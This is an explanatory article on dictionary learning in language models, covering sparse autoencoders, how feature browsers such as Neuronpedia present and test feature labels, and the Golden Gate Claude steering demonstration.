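# Feature browsers and Golden Gate Claude as public demonstrations of dictionary learning

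## Dictionary learning and the demonstrations built on it

Dictionary learning is a method for describing the internal state of a neural network as a combination of simpler parts. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and researchers use dictionary learning to break each list down into a few items, called features, from a large learned set. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

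Dictionary learning is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Two kinds of demonstration introduced it to people outside the field. Feature browsers, the main one being Neuronpedia, are websites where anyone can look through features one at a time. Golden Gate Claude was a version of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned far up. Anthropic put it online for 24 hours in May 2024, and it mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

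### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The models in this field are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations.

A transformer keeps a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector it starts with) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream does no processing itself, but anything one layer passes to a later one goes through it, so it is an attractive place to look for what a model is keeping track of. It has hundreds of dimensions in small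 models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Half of a transformer's layers are multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, whose units are called neurons. Studying a language model by noting what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

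One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. For example, a model with two dimensions could keep track of three concepts, bridges, baseball and Korean, by placing them at equal angles around a circle, with bridges at (1, 0), baseball at (−0.5, 0.87) and Korean at (−0.5, −0.87). To find how strongly a concept is present, one multiplies the activation vector by that concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. A text about bridges alone produces the vector (1, 0), which gives 1 for bridges and −0.5 for each of the others. If negative values count as zero, the result correctly shows that only bridges are present.

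Concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. A text about both bridges and baseball produces (0.5, 0.87), and each concept then reads as 0.5, half its true strength. All three concepts together cancel out to (0, 0), the same result as an empty text. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time. It also shows how polysemantic neurons might arise, because the first coordinate, treated as a neuron, changes for all three concepts.

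*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. The researchers trained small networks on artificial data to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, with some interference between them, and the paper lists triangles like the one above among the shapes this storage can take. Because the researchers had made the data, they knew the true features and could check what the network had stored. Nobody has a list of the true features for a real language model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) still called interference's effect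 on a network's weights a central issue for anyone who wants to get from explaining single examples to explaining a model more broadly.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition does occur in language models, the task is to recover the few directions that make up an activation vector. There are more directions than dimensions, so many different combinations add up to the same vector. The problem is solvable only if the combination is assumed to be sparse, and even then an exact solution is impractical for large cases. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple two-layer network, partly because it can learn from billions of samples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should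 have about the same power.

An SAE works in two steps. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector **x** into a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights and *b*ᵢ a learned constant, the bias. ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up the feature directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus one fixed vector **b**:

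$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a great many activation vectors. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Claude 3 Sonnet, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

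The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Alone, it would allow thousands of features to be active at once. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, which drives most features to zero on any given token. This term includes the length of **d**ᵢ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy.

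For example, an SAE for two-dimensional activations might have three features: bridges in the direction (0.6, 0.8), San Francisco in the direction (0.8, −0.6) and cookery in the direction (−1, 0). The encoder's weights are the same three directions, each with a bias of −0.1, and **b** is zero. Given the activation vector (2.6, 1.8), the encoder computes 3.0 − 0.1 = 2.9 for bridges and 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 for San Francisco. For cookery it computes −2.7, which ReLU turns into zero. The decoder then adds 2.9 × (0.6, 0.8) and 0.9 × (0.8, −0.6) to get (2.46, 1.78), which is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.02.

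Strengths of exactly 3 and 1 would have rebuilt the vector perfectly. With λ at 0.2, however, they give a loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.80, while the slightly lower strengths give 0.02 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.78. Because training minimizes the loss, it pushes the strengths toward the lower values. The sparsity penalty therefore causes some of an SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild.

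No term in the loss makes a feature correspond to a human concept. In the example, "bridges" is a label that someone attaches after looking at the texts on which the feature is active. The loss also leaves out the language model's output. Templeton and colleagues treated a low loss as a useful proxy for a good dictionary because dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best proxy. Researchers have to establish separately whether a feature means what its label suggests and whether the model uses it.

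### *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues made Anthropic's first detailed attempt at dictionary learning, on a model small enough to check thoroughly. Their transformer had one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion samples of the MLP activations, in sizes from 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. The later work on Claude 3 Sonnet used the residual stream instead.

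*Towards Monosemanticity* tries to establish five things about each of a handful of features. The feature should have high specificity, meaning that the concept is usually present when the feature is active. It should also have high sensitivity, meaning that the feature is usually active when the concept is present. It should have fitting effects on the output, it should not simply match a single neuron, and a similar feature should appear in a second model trained from a different random start.

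Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic script feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The feature was less reliable at detecting every instance of Arabic script. For example, it stayed off on several occurrences of the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature was active instead. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. The neuron that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The second model had a feature whose activity correlated with the original at 0.91. The evidence for this feature is strong, but the researchers had picked the feature because a script is easy to define by its characters. They called these examples cherry-picked and pointed out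 that a feature for, say, fantasy games would be much harder to test in this way.

For the rest of the dictionary they relied on judgement. One of the paper's authors scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score for features was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The sample was small, at 162 features and neurons, but the gap was wide. A larger automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude described each feature or neuron, then used the description to guess which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. Its guesses were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

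Another worry was that the features found by dictionary learning might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To test this, the team shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained a new SAE on the result. Many of the new features responded to a single token. The others were active on seemingly arbitrary text, and the researchers could make little sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would. They based this comparison on their own reading of the features, without a score, and invited readers to judge both sets for themselves.

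When the team replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Bricken and colleagues advised taking this estimate of how much of the layer the features account for "with a significant grain of salt", partly because each further step towards 100% probably needs many more features than the last. The researchers also choose the number of features. With 512 features, there was one for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 many more. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they saw the matches between the two models as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

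### Chronology

- Summer 2023: Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, as Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recounts. It started with single neurons and turned to serving interpretability researchers in early 2024.
- 4 October 2023: Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* together with a feature browser that covers 90 dictionaries. Readers could see for each feature the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely.
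- 21 May 2024: Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which took the method from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features.
- 23 May 2024: Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, according to the wiki *Timeline of Claude*. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, found it still running on 24 May behind a small bridge icon, and an update to the company's announcement, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, gives its time online as 24 hours.
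- 6 June 2024: OpenAI released code, a paper and an interactive viewer for 16 million features of its model GPT-4, as Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noted on the day.
- 25 September 2024: The company Goodfire opened an interface for looking up and changing features of Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta. McGrath (2024), in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, introduced it.
- October 2025: Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, published an explainer for general readers with a map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models.
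- May 2026: *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on the preprint server arXiv, two years after its first publication and still under its original date. In the abstract, Templeton and colleagues state that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to judge whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### The question of evidence

A feature browser shows texts on which a feature is active. If the texts share a topic, that is good evidence about when the feature is active. But it reveals little about how often the topic appears while the feature is inactive, and it doesn't show whether the feature affects what the model writes. Changing a feature and observing the output tests that effect directly, and Golden Gate Claude let visitors see the result. But a feature held at an extreme value may have effects that it never has in ordinary use.

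Measurements over a whole dictionary, like the 79% above, describe how much of a model the features cover but cannot confirm that any single label is correct. Comparisons with simpler methods are necessary to find out whether a result required dictionary learning. The announcements and press reports are mainly evidence of what readers learned about the work, which may differ from what the researchers found.

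Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of a feature, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Ten months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic still wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. By then the public could look through millions of features and had been able to talk to a model with one of them turned up. What can each kind of evidence show about a model, and what are its limits?

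## Feature browsers: evidence from texts that activate a feature

A feature browser gives each feature its own page, where visitors use texts and data to work out what the feature responds to. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature is a useful example because the company tested it in more ways than most features. Its full name is 34M/31164353, meaning feature number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of about 34 million features.

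### The parts of a feature page

To build the pages, researchers run a large sample of text through the model and the SAE and record how strongly each feature is active at each token. A page usually starts with short snippets from the texts where the feature was most active, with colours marking its strength at each token. Templeton and colleagues printed examples from the top 20 for each feature they discussed. All five of their snippets for 34M/31164353 name the Golden Gate Bridge. In one, someone describes the park next to it, and in another, a traveller wants to reach it before sunset.

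The strongest activations show only part of what a feature does, so many browsers also include weaker ones. On Anthropic's site, clicking a feature's number opens a larger random sample. Neuronpedia provides samples from several levels of activation strength (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *ConceptViz*). The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

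Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this. The feature's strength might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or the feature might respond fully to central examples and faintly to related ideas. In either case "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a fair label. But the SAE might also have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths. We can't tell which explanation is right from the texts alone.

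A histogram shows how often the feature is active at each strength, leaving out tokens where it is zero. It helps visitors judge how typical the top examples are. If a feature is active on 1,000 tokens but only weakly on 900 of them, the weak examples are a better guide than the top 20 to what usually activates it. Templeton and colleagues argue that the strong activations still matter most, because they have the largest effect on the model's behaviour. They had also observed that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

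Many pages also list the tokens that the feature makes more likely, the only part of the page about the model's output. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final residual stream vector by a list of weights for that token. Multiplying the feature's direction by the same weights gives how much the feature would raise that token's score if it went straight to the output. In the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the features do feed almost directly into the output. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the remaining half of the model's layers can strengthen, cancel or change its effect. For such a feature, the list is a rough guide.

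A feature's effects can also be harder to describe than its inputs. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that writes and revises explanations of both. For the model's first layer, the agent's final explanations scored 0.96 on both input measures. On the output side, its first drafts scored only 0.23, and its revised explanations scored about 0.7.

### Automated labels and their scores

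Inspecting 34 million features at one minute each would take a person more than 60 years without breaks. According to *DECODE* (2026), manual inspection is infeasible even at the more common dictionary sizes of 16,384 to 262,144 features. Browsers therefore rely on labels that a language model writes after reading some of the texts that activate each feature.

The labels depend on the texts available. For the Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels from the top-activating texts in a collection of 36,864 segments of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a million tokens would appear about five times there, so the label for a rare feature may be based on only a few passages. Top-activating texts also leave out weaker activations. The labelling procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse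 Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this by giving the language model up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's range.

The usual way to check a label is to give it to a language model and see how well that model can predict the feature's activity on other texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of this test:

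- In simulation, the language model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, it reads a set of texts and picks out those that contain a token on which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, it reads texts in which certain tokens have marks around them and decides whether the marks are around the right tokens for that feature.

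Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as the probability that the language model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

A high score is easier to get when the inactive texts are easy to rule out. If they are chosen at random, most will be about things like football or tax law, and the label "bridges" will score about as well as "the Golden Gate Bridge". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore includes a harder test, where the inactive texts activate another feature with a similar direction. For the Golden Gate Bridge, these might be texts about other bridges in the area. Using only the strongest examples as active texts can also make the test too easy, since a label written from such examples may fit only those. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features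 in Language Models* (2023) recalculated its scores on randomly chosen fragments and concluded that the high scores did not come from testing on top examples.

### Maps of neighbouring features

Some browsers also show which features are close to each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for features with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County (near San Francisco) are further away, and features for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Templeton and colleagues found similar patterns around a feature for immunology, where diseases, organ systems and laboratory techniques formed separate groups.

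The map also shows feature splitting, where one feature in a smaller dictionary becomes several in a larger one, as happened with the base64 feature in the one-layer model. In this area, the dictionary with 1 million features has one "San Francisco" feature, the one with 4 million has two, and the one with 34 million has eleven more specific ones.

These neighbourhoods give the labels some support. The labels come from texts and the positions come from the SAE's directions, so if the labels were arbitrary, we would not expect features labelled as San Francisco landmarks to be close together. But two features can be close and have related labels even if the model doesn't use them in different ways, or doesn't use them at all.

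Google, in its interpretability explainer, and Goodfire both published maps of a whole dictionary. They used UMAP, a method that places points on a flat surface and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Distances across such a map are much less reliable than local groupings, because two dimensions can't preserve all the distances from a space with thousands. Hussein and colleagues coloured the features on their map by cluster and had a language model name the clusters too. Many of the features are about programming, which they think probably reflects the training data.

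Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* covers a larger model and uses an SAE trained on internet chat data. The company pointed to a cluster of features for precise distinctions between types of behaviour, but said it had not verified that they have distinct effects. Features for repeated parts of the chat format, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, appeared apart from the other features on the map. The map was incomplete because Goodfire had removed about 3.5% of the features as harmful or dead. For a smaller Llama model, it had removed about 30%. Goodfire has since retired the demo, according to a note from February 2026.

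### How Anthropic tested its readings

To show that interpretable features exist, *Scaling Monosemanticity* first tests four: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose these because their straightforward interpretations make automated scoring more reliable, and wrote that they are not representative of the dictionaries as a whole.

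To measure specificity, they took about 1,000 activations of each feature and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, to compare the text with the proposed description. It used this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature has nothing to do with the text |
| 1 | It has a vague connection, or one that is far from the highlighted words |
| 2 | It has a loose connection to the highlighted words, or relates to text near them |
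| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted words |

For all four features, Claude 3 Opus rated texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the feature's description. Scores fell with weaker activations, as they had for the Arabic script feature in the earlier one-layer model. The transit feature, for example, responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. The ratings are good evidence that the four features are specific when strongly active, but they don't measure sensitivity, because the test included only texts that activated the feature.

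Two further results show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature does more than match the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The feature was strongly active on each sentence, and no other feature had a higher average activation. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

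The researchers also tested whether dictionary learning had found anything not already visible in single neurons. They compared the activity of a random set of features from their smallest dictionary with that of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means it accounted for at most 9% of the variation in the feature's activity. The researchers also checked the best matches for some of the features by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

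To test whether features are easier to interpret than neurons, the researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each and used it to predict activity on texts it had not seen. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for features on average, and features also scored higher for specificity on the 0 to 3 scale. Because the sample was random, it is better evidence about the dictionary than the four showcase features are. But neurons are a weak baseline, since researchers had turned to dictionary learning because neurons are hard to interpret.

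### Specificity without sensitivity

Suppose a sample contains a million short texts, of which 400 mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature is active on 100 of the texts, and 95 of those mention the bridge. The feature's specificity is 95 out of 100, or 95%. Its sensitivity is 95 out of 400, or about 24%.

A page of top examples only gives visitors an idea of what share of the texts that activate the feature are about the bridge. The top 20 might well all be about it, which would make the feature look perfect, but the page leaves out the 305 texts that mention the bridge without activating the feature. Someone who used the feature to find discussions of the bridge would miss three out of four of them.

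The label's score probably won't reveal the problem either. Suppose a detection test uses 50 active texts and 50 inactive ones, chosen at random from the 999,900 inactive texts. Only 305 of those mention the bridge, so the test has about a 1.5% chance of including even one. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would therefore get an excellent score almost every time.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they found sensitivity harder to assess than specificity, because unbiased sets of texts about a concept are hard to produce and a feature may stand for something narrower than its top examples suggest. The Wikipedia sentences were their basic check, but the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article refers to the bridge about as clearly as any text could, so the result doesn't show how the feature responds to a passing mention.

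In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to estimate sensitivity for thousands of features at once. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it. Bad labels can't distort the result because the method doesn't use labels. In early trials, adding automated labels to the instructions made the new snippets less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

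The researchers applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 1 million features. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But 82 of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 were active on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the snippets were at fault, people compared some of the failed ones with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed snippets indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts, so the features were failing to activate on texts that should have activated them.

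Those 82 features are about 6% of the well-labelled ones, so low sensitivity was the exception in this test. But Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they started with. They left out features that were too rare or that stopped responding when the text around the token was cut short, which may have favoured simple features. They also found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay off when a feature for algebra is active, because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer features.

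This measure also differs from the one in the invented example. Tian and colleagues measure whether a feature responds to texts like its own examples, while a visitor to a browser wants to know whether it responds to whatever the label describes. If a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active only on tourists' accounts of the bridge, the language model will write more such accounts and the feature will score well, even though it doesn't activate on engineering reports or traffic news about the bridge.

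### The interpretability illusion

Before anyone built browsers for SAE features, researchers knew that top examples could mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in each of four collections of text.

Neuron 221 in the last layer showed a different pattern in each of three collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A browser built from any one of these collections would have shown a clear pattern, but a label based on that pattern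 would have been misleading.

The team then tested how common this was. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. They also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions in the model's activation space. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

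Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several collections.

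The result does not apply directly to dictionary learning. It concerns neurons and random directions in a vector for a whole sentence, whereas an SAE feature is active on only a few tokens and its direction is learned in training. Mixed data may also make the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a consistent pattern means more when the examples come from the Pile, a dataset made up of many smaller ones. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one type of text. Neuronpedia's examples for Gemma Scope come from a version of the Pile. The illusion is even less likely for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because its meaning stayed the same across languages and in pictures.

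### Good scores from untrained models

Automated scores test whether a label predicts a feature's activity on new texts, but they may not solve this problem. To test what the scores measure, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on copies of Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They had replaced the copies' trained weights with random numbers, so these models had learned nothing. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

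In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained originals. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits the earlier comparison between a trained one-layer model and its shuffled copy. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, as a control, the scores dropped almost to chance.

The control suggests how a model with random weights can have interpretable features. Normally, a token such as "bridge" starts from the same vector each time it appears. Random layers change that vector in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a direction for the token. The label "the word 'bridge'" would then be correct and score highly, even though the model has learned nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues left open whether random layers only preserve this kind of structure from the text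 or also add to it.

The researchers found a difference that didn't show up in the scores. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. In the random models, features at every depth mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. The researchers argued that a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model has learned, but stressed that they were not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. There may be other evidence for a single feature. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to a Greek sentence and to photographs, so it can't be a detector for one English token.

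In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from them. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Parts of each SAE could still learn, which makes the result less damaging to ordinary SAEs. In the version with slight movement, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, enough for one that started perpendicular to a concept to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. But the experiment confirms that a dictionary can score well without learning its directions freely.

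### Testing a hypothesis from a browser

Many researchers would reply that inspection is only meant to produce hypotheses, which other tests then check. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic described automated labels this way in 2024. Li and colleagues designed *ConceptViz* around the same idea. After finding a feature, users enter their own sentences to see whether it responds as expected, then use the feature to steer the model and see whether the output changes.

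*Scaling Monosemanticity* has a good example of the first kind of check. Templeton and colleagues noticed that one feature was active on a short Python program where someone had typed "rihgt" instead of "right". That suggested several possible labels, so they wrote new texts to tell them apart:

1. They made the same mistake in two other programming languages, C and Scheme. The feature was active, so it was not specific to Python.
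2. They put "rihgt" in a set of walking directions in English. The feature stayed off, so it was not a general detector of typing errors.
3. They tried programs with no spelling mistakes that divided by zero or gave a function an invalid input. The feature was active again, so it was not limited to spelling mistakes in code.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" concludes that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, and adds that the tests did not show that it covers all of them. Someone who had seen only the first program might reasonably have labelled the feature "typing errors", and the second test would have proved them wrong. The tests included texts that should activate the feature and a text that should not.

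The reply is a fair defence of browsers as a research tool, but it depends on someone running the tests. Ronge and colleagues point out that automated labels are based entirely on activating texts, not on how the feature influences the model. They argue that researchers have to rely heavily on steering to catch mistakes because there are too many features to interpret by hand. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes when they repeated parts of Anthropic's work on an open Llama model. Testing the code error feature required several programs written for the purpose and a researcher who could think of rival explanations. For most of the millions of other features, a visitor has only the activating texts, an automated label and sometimes a score.

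## Neuronpedia: from a labelling game to a public archive of model internals

Neuronpedia is more interactive, because visitors can enter their own texts and change a feature's strength. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons rather than for SAE features, and soon turned it into a game.

### The labelling game

Players saw one neuron at a time, along with texts that activate it strongly. They could vote for an existing explanation of what the neuron responds to, or write a new one. Lin recounts that the game had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. He hoped the explanations would help train models to explain neurons accurately.

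Lin scored the explanations by simulation, using a method OpenAI had published in May 2023. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4 wrote the explanations and simulated the neurons' activity from them, as The Decoder describes in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. In the game, players wrote the explanations instead. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit the first version of the simulation and scoring to William Saunders in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Saunders also advised Lin informally.

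Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, which is about what we would expect if players were exactly as good as GPT-4. Players also saw any existing explanation first, so they probably wrote their own mostly where they thought it was poor. GPT-4's explanations were also a low standard for comparison. When OpenAI announced its method, it reported that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did and that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more.

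Lin pointed out that the scorer often failed to account for context. Suppose a neuron activates most strongly on the word "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is "cat with a colour before it", but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher. This may be because both explanations predict the same activity if every "cat" in the test texts follows a colour, and the shorter one is easier to apply. Their predictions would differ on texts that mention cats without a colour.

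Even an explanation with a perfect score would have left out what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help the model count sentences. An explanation based on the input text would be the same in both cases.

Neurons were also a poor choice of unit because many are polysemantic. Lin had added a few thousand SAE features by the time he released the game publicly. He closed it in early 2024 because he thought it served only one part of one research question.

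### The turn to sparse autoencoders

The new direction came largely from Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 Small. In a reply to Bloom, collected in *All of Johnny Lin's Comments + Replies*, Lin wrote that he had uploaded more than 3,000 of Bloom's features for each of the 12 layers. He had also added a page layout modelled on Anthropic's feature browser.

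Lin and Bloom (2024), in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, presented the site as shared infrastructure for SAE research, like the public databases that biologists use for genomes. They argued that every group working on SAEs was having to solve the same engineering problems, such as producing and storing pages for huge numbers of features. A visitor to the site can now do the following:

- **Search by meaning.** The site compares a query with the features' labels and returns the closest matches. This works only as well as the labels do, so a search for "bridges" will miss a bridge feature with a bad label.
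- **Search by running a text.** The site runs the visitor's text through the model and lists the features that are most active on it. This doesn't depend on labels. In 2024 it covered about 300,000 features of GPT-2 Small.
- **Test a feature.** Lin and Bloom included live testing because the strongest examples can be misleading. Their demonstration used a feature that seemed to be about *Star Wars*. They entered a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, two of its characters, and the feature was active on both names.
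- **Steer a model.** The visitor chooses a feature and a strength, and the model answers with that feature turned up or down.
- **Share and download.** Nearly every page has its own link, and visitors can collect features into lists and comment on them. Since March 2024, researchers' programs have also been able to request data through an API, an interface for software. Neuronpedia calls this the world's first interpretability API.

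Lin and Bloom acknowledged that the automated labels, which came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, were "not currently amazing" and that the science of SAEs was far from settled. They hoped the site would help researchers discover sooner if SAEs were a poor method. Neuronpedia later added material from AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods outperformed SAEs.

Laboratories also began to present their work on the site. In July 2024 it published the demo for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a "beginner-friendly introduction to interpretability" based on the small model Gemma 2 2B. The demo has explanatory tips and separate sections for caveats and technical details, so it is the part of Neuronpedia that most clearly addresses people outside the field. When announcing the SAEs, Google DeepMind (2024) thanked Lin, Bloom and their colleague Curt Tigges for their help with the demo.

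The follow-up demo, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2*, has a narrower audience. It concentrates on safety-relevant features of Gemma 3 27B and directs newcomers to the first demo. It opened before all the feature pages and labels were ready. Neuronpedia first expected to finish them by 26 January 2026, and then by 14 February.

### The size of the archive and its funding

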